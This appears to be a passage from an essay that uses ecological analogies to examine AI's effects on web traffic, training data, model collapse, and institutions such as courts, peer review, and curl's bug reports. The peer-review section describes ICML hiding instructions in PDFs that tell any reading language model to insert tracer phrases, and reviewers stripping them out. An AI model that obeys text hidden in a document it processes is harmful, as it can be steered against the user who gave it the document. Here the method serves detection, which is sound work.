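Google has argued that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached or how quickly they left. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. People who lost the overviews were as satisfied with their searches as people who kept them. The participants were active desktop users from a survey platform, so phone users may behave differently.

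An earlier study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), covered 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source inside the summary on 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. This comparison is weaker because summaries appear more often on some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of questions that began with words such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when a war ended may not need to click anything, with or without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures and acknowledges that they can't establish cause.

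Wikipedia seems to have lost less. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in 2025. Over the rest of 2024, monthly search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

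Those percentages understate the effect on people who saw overviews, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits dropped by 12 to 14%. Google also showed overviews on far fewer searches in 2024 than it does now.

Chatbots send readers to other sites even less often than search engines do. Research that Liu cites found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

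### Whether people write less

Wikipedia's total readership is a messier measure, because people stop reading an encyclopedia for many reasons. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*.

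Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic around May 2025 that looked human but came from bots built to evade detection. The 8% fall in human readers appeared after the Foundation reclassified the visits from March to August. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, the true fall was smaller. Bots that Wikipedia recognises made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, nearly half as many as people make in an average year.

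In January, a writer in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cited a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025 but doubted that AI summaries were the main reason. The writer thinks younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles, and concluded that "AI is an accelerant, not the fire". In May, another contributor compared page views for 5,000 important articles in several languages in 2016–2019 with those in the year to March 2026, and found a widespread decline. The earlier period ended almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the comparison can't separate AI's effect from older causes. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), in its draft annual plan, nevertheless calls the fall in page views and Google referrals "a structural shift".

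Losing readers matters to the loop only if it leads to less writing. Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, and the Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The evidence so far is mixed. A study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that after ChatGPT's launch, Wikipedia articles that resembled its answers lost more readers than other articles did. The study found weaker evidence that volunteers edited those articles less.

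The clearest loss of writing is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it after ChatGPT's release with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. They first estimated a 16% fall in activity within weeks, a figure that Ghafouri (2025) repeats in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*. The version they published in 2024 puts the fall at about 25% within six months. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of the remaining posts did not change, so the site lost more than repetitive beginners' questions. These findings concern the ChatGPT of 2022 and 2023, which was a much weaker programmer than today's assistants.

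After an AI training data set included images from one platform, the photographers who took them left the platform at a higher rate and uploaded less, according to research that Liu cites.

Reddit communities, by contrast, gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, according to another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the overviews cite it often, although it rarely ranks among the top ordinary results. The overviews may bring in people who would otherwise never have found the discussions.

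### How much is machine-made

In October 2026 the music streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks get only 1 to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, so that share overstates how much people listened to them.

Deezer causes part of the gap between uploads and streams by labeling AI-generated tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. The two percentages also differ because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of older music. New songs by people would also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads.

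AI-generated text on the web is harder to count because detectors make mistakes and many writers mix a chatbot's words with their own. In 2025 the search-marketing firm Ahrefs checked 900,000 newly found pages and estimated that about three quarters contained some AI-generated text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-generated. Graphite, another marketing firm, sampled 65,000 English articles from a public archive of the web and classed an article as AI-generated if its detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By that rule, AI-generated articles were as common as human-written ones by late 2024, and their share then stopped growing. However, Graphite classed about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results as human-written.

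Machine-made work, then, makes up a much larger share of the music and text that is published than of what people play and read. A company that trained a music model on every new upload to Deezer would, on some days, be training it mostly on machine-made songs. If it trained on the songs people play instead, it would use very few machine-made ones.

Some machine-made text exists mainly for other machines to read. In *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, Gorchinskaya cites an estimate that one network of sites spreading Russian narratives publishes 3 million fake news articles a year, more than the roughly 2 million stories Reuters writes. Few people may ever see those articles, but NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda in about a third of their answers to its queries.

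### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when models learn mainly from the output of other models. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation "model collapse".

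Rare items disappear first. Imagine an archive of 1,000 repair guides like those on Ines's site. Of these, 800 cover popular sewing machines, and the other 200 cover 100 rare machines, with two guides each. Suppose a model learns the archive perfectly, so that each guide it writes has a 0.2% chance of being about any particular rare machine. It writes 1,000 guides, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them covers a given rare machine is:

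0.998^1000 ≈ 0.135

About 14 of the 100 rare machines therefore vanish in one round. A machine left with a single guide is more likely to vanish in the next round, and a machine with none can't come back. On average, about 54 are gone after five rounds and 71 after ten. The archive still has 1,000 correct guides, and owners of popular machines notice nothing. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when small populations lose rare gene variants by chance. Real models do worse because they also make mistakes and tend to favour whatever is common.

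The example assumes that each batch of guides replaces the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that new text on the web is added to the old text. If the original 1,000 guides stay in the archive, every rare machine always has at least two guides.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the error grows by a factor of at most

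1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacement multiplies the error by 10 and accumulation by no more than 1.55. They saw the same contrast in language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate molecules and images.

Later work found limits to this reassurance. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, in a simplified setting, even 1% of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues found that when developers could train on only a fixed-size sample of the accumulating data, quality declined, but more slowly than when new data replaced old data, and tended to level off.

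As of 2026, the leading models seem unlikely to suffer a general breakdown like the one in Shumailov's experiment, and they have kept improving while the web filled with machine-made text. Their developers keep older human writing, filter what they add, and deliberately train on machine-made material that they can check, such as code that passes its tests. The loss of rare items is harder to rule out, because testing models on common tasks wouldn't reveal it.

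### Information that goes out of date

Keeping the human archive does nothing for the owner of a sewing machine that goes on sale next year. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, built an economic model around this problem. In its simpler form, where nobody lies, the stock of information Q changes according to:

dQ/dt = [(1 − λ) × v/c]^(1/(ε − σ)) − δQ

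The bracketed term is the flow of new information, and δ is the rate at which old information goes out of date. People spend a share λ of their searching and reading time with intermediaries such as chatbots and the remaining 1 − λ with the producers, who earn money from visits. New information has value v and costs c to produce. ε measures how steeply costs rise as a producer publishes more, and σ measures how much reading time grows when there is more to read.

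The ratio v/c depends on Q, the stock of information. When almost no information exists, a reporter has nothing to build on, so new facts are very expensive to find. When the stock is enormous, one more fact is worth little, so the ratio is highest somewhere in between. As a result, the stock can settle at a healthy level, but if it falls too far it keeps falling to zero. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this "information collapse". It differs from model collapse because it affects the supply of facts rather than a model.

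A rise in λ always lowers the stock. With the illustrative values that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their charts, the stock settles at about 6.2 units when intermediaries take 20% of people's time and about 5.0 when they take 40%. Solving the equation for higher values gives about 3.5 at 50%. Just above 50%, no positive stock can last. The stock also becomes more vulnerable to temporary shocks. At 20% it recovers as long as it stays above about 1.5, but at 40% it has to stay above about 2.1. Because these values are invented, they can't be used to predict when a real news industry would fail, but they show that a slow decline can give little warning of a sudden one. As in Gurney and Lawton's model of habitat, the outcome depends on whether renewal keeps up with decay.

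AI also makes information easier to find and use, which could either encourage or discourage people from producing more of it. It lowers the cost of research, but when news spreads instantly there is less to gain from discovering it first. Easier access can still leave people with less information if the total shrinks. If people could once use half of 100 facts and can now use 60% of 70, they have 42 facts instead of 50. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the work extends a paradox he described with Sanford Grossman in 1980, that nobody would pay to collect information if market prices already reflected all of it.

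The fuller version of the model lets producers lie. In its simplest case, the share of new information that is false is:

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here ω is the share of readers who can recognise a lie, and θ is the cost of a lie relative to the truth. The formula applies when the product inside the brackets is at most 1; above that, nobody lies. If σ is 0.5, 60% of readers can recognise lies, and a lie costs 40% as much as the truth, the product is exactly 1 and P is zero. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 30% of the cost of the truth, P rises to about 59%. λ doesn't appear in this formula because lost visits shrink the output of truth and lies alike, without changing the mix.

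The model leaves out subscriptions, and it leaves out reputation, which gives a newspaper a reason not to lie. It also treats AI as an outside force, although AI companies choose how much attention to take. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that a monopolist would have some reason to keep news producers in business, since it needs future news, while competing companies might not limit how much attention they take. They also point out that AI's mistakes currently protect producers, because readers still check the sources. Better AI would remove that protection.

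### More people who can use it

Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, makes the opposing case in *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, written for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. She accepts that the old business is dying, citing a worldwide fall of a third in Google's search traffic to publishers in the year to November 2025. But she thinks the market for trustworthy information is probably growing, because AI helps people understand things they could already reach. Anyone can download a city's budget or a public health study, but few people can make sense of either. A chatbot can translate and explain these documents and pick out the parts that affect a particular tenant or farmer.

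Fang expects AI to make some reporting affordable for the first time, such as coverage in small languages. She thinks publishers should sell the work behind an article as well as the article itself. Her example is iTromsø, a Norwegian newspaper with 25 editorial staff, which used statistical methods to test whether Airbnb rentals raise house prices and published the uncertainty with the results. The same analysis could run continuously for many cities and supply results to a renter's AI assistant in Barcelona.

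Fang and Stiglitz agree that readers are moving to intermediaries but disagree about whether producers can find another way to earn a living. Fang admits that the opportunity she describes may not come about. Agarwal and Sen found that people were just as satisfied without AI Overviews, but this is only weak evidence against large gains for users. Their participants were Americans doing everyday searches on a desktop computer, while Fang's argument is mostly about people whom existing publishers serve badly.

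AI answers may also broaden what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which the Washington Post showed 10,922 of 37,561 readers an AI answer above its search results. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased how much information they had in common. However, the newspaper ran the search itself, so it kept the readers. Ghafouri argues on theoretical grounds that AI makes writing within each field more uniform, but that uniform pieces are easier to combine across fields, provided that people question what the AI gives them.

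### Tests for an ecosystem engineer

Chatbots and AI search pass the third-party test because they change the shared store of writing for everybody. A programmer who searches for an error message in 2026 may find nothing because the person who got the same error in 2023 asked ChatGPT in private instead of posting the question publicly. Lost readers are not evidence for passing the test. When an AI Overview takes a visitor from Ines, the two are competing for the same reader, and Jones and colleagues don't count competition as ecosystem engineering.

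Lost clicks don't clearly pass the persistence test either, since people whose browsers hid the overviews clicked more within the same two weeks. Changes to the body of online writing do pass, because an answer that nobody posted stays missing and a machine-made article stays online until someone deletes it.

AI comes closest to niche construction in its effects on later systems. Earlier models wrote some of the text that later models learn from, and they discouraged people from writing more of it. A model can learn from text written by another company's model, just as a beaver can inherit a pond from an unrelated beaver. AI also changes the selection pressure on websites, whose survival now depends partly on whether AI systems cite them. Gorchinskaya describes publishers having to learn "generative engine optimization", or writing so that AI systems will pick up their work.

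The last link in the loop is still the least certain. The collapse experiments used small models and artificial conditions, and nobody can train a model on the web as it would be today if chatbots had never appeared.

### Paying for data and choosing it

Unlike a beaver, an AI company can pay for the material it uses and choose which parts of its inheritance to accept. Payment could reduce how much writing is lost when producers lose readers. If AI companies paid producers a fraction s of what a direct visit would have earned, the term 1 − λ in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's equation would become 1 − λ + sλ. When intermediaries take 60% of people's time, the stock collapses under the illustrative values if s is zero. If s is a fifth, the stock can settle at about 4, provided it hasn't already fallen too far.

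Licensing deals may not reach the producers who need them. According to Gorchinskaya, they made frequent headlines in 2024, became much rarer in 2025, and go mostly to the largest publishers. In an interview she quotes, Nick Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, says this is because AI companies no longer need to buy training data but will pay for current news. That makes sense in the model's terms, because current news keeps going out of date. Such deals do little for Ines, whose guides are neither breaking news nor part of a large catalogue.

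Agarwal and Sen add that a licence fee can replace advertising income but not the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber. Wikipedia has no advertising income to lose, but the Wikimedia Foundation now bills heavy users such as Google and Meta for access and slows down some of the programs that copy its pages, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

A right to opt out seems to achieve less than payment. Until 2026 a website could leave Google's AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. After an order from the British competition regulator, Google added a setting that removes a site from the overviews without lowering its ordinary rank, and opened it to every site on 31 August 2026. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank but stopped appearing as sources. A week after the setting opened to every site, more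 than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers (programs that collect text for AI companies) were still appearing. There was still no sign of sites leaving by mid-November.

Liu suggests that a site that leaves Google's AI overviews loses its place to a competitor, so staying may be each site's best choice even if all of them would prefer that the overviews didn't exist. Google gets content for free that rival AI companies have to buy, because those companies can't offer comparable search traffic in return. Liu thinks publishers are more likely to benefit from better terms, including payment, attribution and collective bargaining, than from the right to leave.

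Developers can weaken the feedback from machine-made text to later models by choosing their training data. They can keep text from before November 2022, discard pages that a detector flags, or favour what people read over what machines publish. Together, these choices are probably a large part of why models haven't collapsed, but they can't replace text that people never wrote, such as Ines's guide.

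Publishers can also choose to block AI crawlers. Research that Liu cites found that reputable news sites do so several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. The text open to crawlers can therefore get worse even if nobody writes less, and developers may have to buy licences to regain access to the better sites.

When a programmer takes a problem to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the conversation is private. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to keep the exchange and learn from it, but its competitors and other programmers with the same problem can't.

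## Institutions under strain, and their power to change the rules

People posted less on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared, but courts, employers, scientific conferences and volunteer software projects now receive more writing than their staff can read. Most of them never set a limit on submissions and relied on the effort of writing to keep the volume down.

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because so many came from chatbots, apparently sent by people who had pasted its guidelines into one. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that AI text is flooding every system that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much it received.

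### Effort as a filter

Effort kept numbers down, and it also selected for suitable people, because those with the best chance were the most likely to try. Suppose 200 people see a job advertisement, 20 of them are well suited to the job, and a decent letter takes two hours to write. A well-suited person has a 10% chance of an interview, and anyone else has a 1% chance. If everyone thinks an interview is worth 30 hours of work, sending a letter is worth three hours to a well-suited person and 18 minutes to anyone else, so only the well-suited people write. The employer gets 20 letters and, at six minutes each, reads them all in two hours.

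If AI cuts the time it takes to write a letter to five minutes, all 200 people apply, and reading every letter takes 20 hours. An employer who still has two hours and picks letters at random will read about two from suitable applicants. Because suitable applicants now have a lower chance of being read, they answer more advertisements, and other employers receive more letters too.

A good cover letter used to be some evidence that its writer wanted the job and could do it. Once anyone can produce one with AI, it stops being evidence, even for a candidate who has never used AI. This change is closer to a beaver's dam than the longer queue of letters is, since the queue is ordinary competition for the reader's time rather than ecosystem engineering.

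The old filter was unfair because it also kept out people who would have done the job well but were short of time or wrote poorly.

### Job applications

The best evidence that cover letters lost their value comes from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that, in the site's market for coding jobs, tailoring an application to the job was a real signal of a worker's ability before language models spread, and a much weaker one afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) looked at AI-assisted cover letters on the same site and found that employers began to discount letters within six months. It found no evidence that fewer people were matched with jobs or that wages changed.

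That is a mild outcome, but Freelancer.com limits how many applications each worker can send, and its employers may have better evidence of ability than employers elsewhere. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic and that it is harder to know who can do the job (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Some of that rise may come from a slow job market.

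Employers have no common rule for dealing with this. Some now interview applicants with AI (Human Resources Director, 2026, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*). Others reject applications that look machine-made. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). The figure counts employers who suspect at least one such mistake, so it doesn't show how many candidates lost out. It does suggest that candidates who write fluently without help now risk being rejected for it.

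### Peer review

Scientists check one another's papers before publication, usually without pay. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the conference requires many authors to review papers in return. AI-written papers account for only some of the increase, because the field has also grown.

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025. For 2026, its organisers surveyed reviewers in November and had a new system in place by the time reviewing began in the new year. Authors could require a complete ban for their own paper. Otherwise, reviewers could use a model to understand the paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the work.

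*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested the rules. Among papers whose authors had accepted limited use, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. This had no visible effect on acceptance. The organisers accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. The ban did change what reviewers did, since a program that detects AI text classed 52% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban, against 37% under limited use. Reviews under limited use were also about 7% longer. Because reviewers in both groups used models, the experiment compares two rules and can't show what reviewing would be like without AI.

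The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF that told any language model reading it to include two phrases, chosen at random from about 170,000, in its answer. This caught 398 authors who were reviewing in return for their own submissions, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers. The method flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In a later anonymous survey that excluded everyone already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The method will probably catch fewer people next time, since reviewers who have heard of it can copy only the visible text.

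Detection software is a poor substitute. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews from another 2026 machine-learning conference, ICLR. One classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the other classed 5%. A conference that punished reviewers on this evidence would accuse the writers of either a quarter or a twentieth of its reviews, depending on which detector it used.

The AAAI conference responded by giving papers an official AI review, and its system wrote all the reviews in under 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The AI misread some tables and equations, though, and had trouble telling serious problems from small ones. AI review doesn't bring back the effort of writing a paper as a filter on submissions, but it makes that filter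 less necessary.

### Invented citations in court

A chatbot can write a legal brief in a minute, but checking whether the cases it cites exist takes as long as it did before. In 2023 a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. It was widely reported, and many people expected it to serve as a warning.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of such cases. It had 206 in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. Part of the growth is due to courts becoming more alert to such material, and the list leaves out errors that nobody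 noticed.

Lawyers are responsible for many of these filings, but according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), about 60% of the American cases on Charlotin's list involve people without lawyers. These people are also filing more lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of them before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Their average number of cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the total number of cases rose by only 2.9%.

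Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, courts dismissed 61% of those that looked AI-written and 54% of the others, although the first group cited more law. So a polished complaint is now only weak evidence of a sound case. The rise in complaints may still be good news for people who had a real grievance and couldn't afford a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson's comparison can't prove that AI caused the rise.

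Judges first responded by punishing people one at a time, which has not stopped the growth in cases. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) noted that fines on well-known lawyers seemed to have had little effect, and quoted Charlotin on ten cases that came from ten courts in a single day. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that no central body tracks the penalties, so nobody can tell which ones deter.

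Broader rules took about three years. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended its rules on 28 May, effective 15 June, so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". In a separate order, the court said that one statewide rule would work better than the differing requirements that had developed around the state. Texas has proposed a similar rule. It is too early to tell whether the Florida rule works, but I don't expect much from it alone, because a litigant who believes a chatbot's citations will sign in good faith.

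Better models won't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT. False citations fell from about 25% with the early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check.

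They also tested AI as a checker. GPT-5, using search tools, caught 84% of the errors planted in extracts from briefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55%, so only about four in ten warnings were correct. A clerk using it would spend much of the day checking warnings about real cases. They tested no models released after 2025, and current ones may do better.

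One repair did work. Castel had attached an invented case, "Varghese", to his 2023 ruling as an example, and the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its text as though it were law, with links to other cases that didn't exist. If the text had stayed there, a later lawyer or chatbot might have found it in a trusted source, which would have been a harmful form of ecological inheritance. Within a few days the databases replaced the text with a picture of the page, and they now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented cases. By June 2026 only one other court had cited "Varghese", in a ruling about a lawyer's misconduct.

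### Bug reports

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with billions of installations. A small team led by the programmer Daniel Stenberg checks every report of a security flaw in it, and until 2026 the project paid for good ones. In 2025 it began to receive large numbers of reports that chatbots had invented, some of them about functions that don't exist. The share that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux news site.

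The team has changed its rules repeatedly since then.

| Date in 2026 | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | No more payments, and reports go to GitHub instead of the reporting site HackerOne | The team called the move to GitHub a mistake and went back to HackerOne in March |
| July | No vulnerability reports for a month | Reports resumed in August and reached about ten a day for a time in October |
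| 26 October | The team handles low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that others can help | Ten days later an AI scanner sent 45 claims at once |
| November | A claim needs to be more serious to count as a vulnerability at all | The team reclassified 36 of the 45 as ordinary bugs |

By April, after the payments had ended, the false reports had almost gone and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder and was the main author of the rule ending payments, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The AI had got better at finding real flaws. The rule may also have helped, since people had less reason to send rubbish without payments.

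The project then had too many good reports. In May they were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better ones take longer. The difficulty of finding flaws had been limiting the number of true reports as well as false ones.

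Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the common advice that the team ignore any report AI had a hand in, because the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed. He adds that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months. The project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses to assign one an official number, another body can assign it on appeal.

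The 45 claims came from a service Anthropic runs to scan important free software, which the project had chosen to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Three more weren't bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. He is considering whether to stay in the programme.

Some of the team's responses create more work or risk. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that whenever the project publishes a fix, people use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby, and that handling flaws in public gives attackers slightly longer to use them. The team has also cut the number of code changes each contributor may have waiting for review to two, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). This brings back a limit on volume, which applies whether or not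 a contributor used AI.

### Laws, and firms that plan around them

Critics of the ecological comparison often argue, with some reason, that institutions can restrict AI systems in ways that mussels can't restrict the sea stars that eat them. Florida's judges bound every lawyer in the state with one order, and the curl project closed its doors for a month. Italy blocked ChatGPT, the Justice Department made RealPage redesign its software, and some publishers have bargained with AI companies for payment.

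The European Union's AI Act shows the strength and limits of this power. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and it classes programs that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Hiring, which AI had already changed by 2025, will therefore go without these protections until more than six years after the Act was proposed.

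Firms can bargain with the institutions that regulate them, and in this case they influenced the timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act.

Firms may also redesign their products to avoid the Act's high-risk class. A hiring program can fall outside that class if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, and does not profile people. A firm whose software scores applicants from 0 to 100 could instead have it sort applications into four folders by type of experience and leave the judging to a recruiter. If the recruiter has time for only one folder, the sorting still determines which applications go unread. Regulators or courts might not accept the redesign, but the firm has a reason to try it until they rule.

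In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues that firms generally behave this way, splitting systems into parts to stay under a threshold, moving functions to other countries or swapping a regulated practice for an equivalent one. The rule then becomes part of the environment to which everyone adapts. Paz doesn't measure this, and his source on firms' behaviour is a 2021 paper, from before the Act became law. Better evidence comes from French employment law, in which many obligations begin when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has many firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. I expect AI firms to cluster below their thresholds too, but the Act's hiring duties have not begun, so nobody has been able to check.

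A rule can still do some good when firms organize themselves to avoid it. The redesigned hiring program no longer gives anyone a score, which may be an improvement, and a French firm with 49 employees must still follow every rule that applies to firms of that size.

### Defences that evolve

An ecologist could reply that mussels aren't helpless either. The Asian shore crab reached the east coast of the United States in 1988. In 2006 Aaren Freeman and James Byers reported that mussels from southern New England, where the crab was established, grew thicker shells when kept in water that carried its scent. Mussels from further north, where the crab had not yet arrived, did not. The defence seems to have evolved in about 15 years, and it lets a mussel thicken its shell before any crab attacks it.

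Biologists use the term *arms race* for predators and prey, and it also suits some of the institutional responses. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), another version of Schneier and Sanders's essay, applies it to courts, employers and schools that answer AI with AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) calls the contest in scientific publishing "adversarial co-evolution". When a reviewer learns to strip out hidden instructions and a conference then hides them better, they adapt to each other rather like a snail and a sea star.

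But the northern mussels did not respond to a crab that their ancestors had never met, and the response could spread by natural selection only after crabs had eaten some of the mussels that lacked it. People can act on a danger before it harms anyone. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, but because a bill already existed, legislators could add them during the negotiations.

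People can also agree on a defence. Florida's rule took effect for every filing in the state at 12:01 one morning, whereas a thicker shell takes generations to spread through offspring. Curl's security team discussed and agreed on its October rule, which invites outsiders to help with the reports. People can also warn each other, as mussels in neighbouring bays can't do about crabs. More than two dozen software projects told Stenberg within days that they had the same problem as curl.

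Institutions' advantage in speed depends on who makes the rule. Stenberg's team can change a policy in a week. The AI Act's hiring duties will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application, which is less time than the mussels needed but slow compared with the pace of the technology. Institutions can also plan ahead, but the courts, ICML and curl made their main rules only after the harm had begun.

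Of the powers institutions have, switching a system off is the least like anything a mussel can do, and it gets harder to use as institutions adopt AI themselves. Curl could refuse reports for a month because it still relied on people to read them. A conference that needs AI reviewers to get through 24,000 papers, or an employer that uses AI for all its interviews, would first have to find people to do that work.

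## AI systems that change their surroundings on purpose

An institution that wants to limit how an AI system changes its surroundings has to know how those changes come about. Some changes need no planning. A cow's hoofprint can fill with rain and become a tiny pond, but hooves didn't evolve to make ponds. Dam building evolved because it helped earlier beavers survive, but a beaver still doesn't plan how its dam will change the valley. Lars Wilsson, a Swedish zoologist who raised beavers in captivity, found that they would pile material against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. A human engineer, by contrast, pictures the lake before damming the river.

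AI systems can cause change in all three ways. Suppose a news app chooses the top story for each reader. It predicts that a football story will be popular and puts it at the top, so more people read it. The extra readers are a side effect, like the hoofprint. The developers might also test many versions of the app and keep those that predict readers' clicks best. They may keep a version that turns people into football fans, because fans are easy to predict. Training has then favoured the change because of what it achieves, as natural selection favoured the dam. Finally, the owner might want readers to prefer football, because football stories are cheap, and tell the staff to make that happen. A user, such as a betting company that floods the app with football stories, could have the same aim, and so could an AI system that made its own plans.

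Readers end up with more football in each case, but the remedies differ. Nobody can forbid the owner's plan if the owner has none, and further training by the developers can't remove a plan that came from the owner.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

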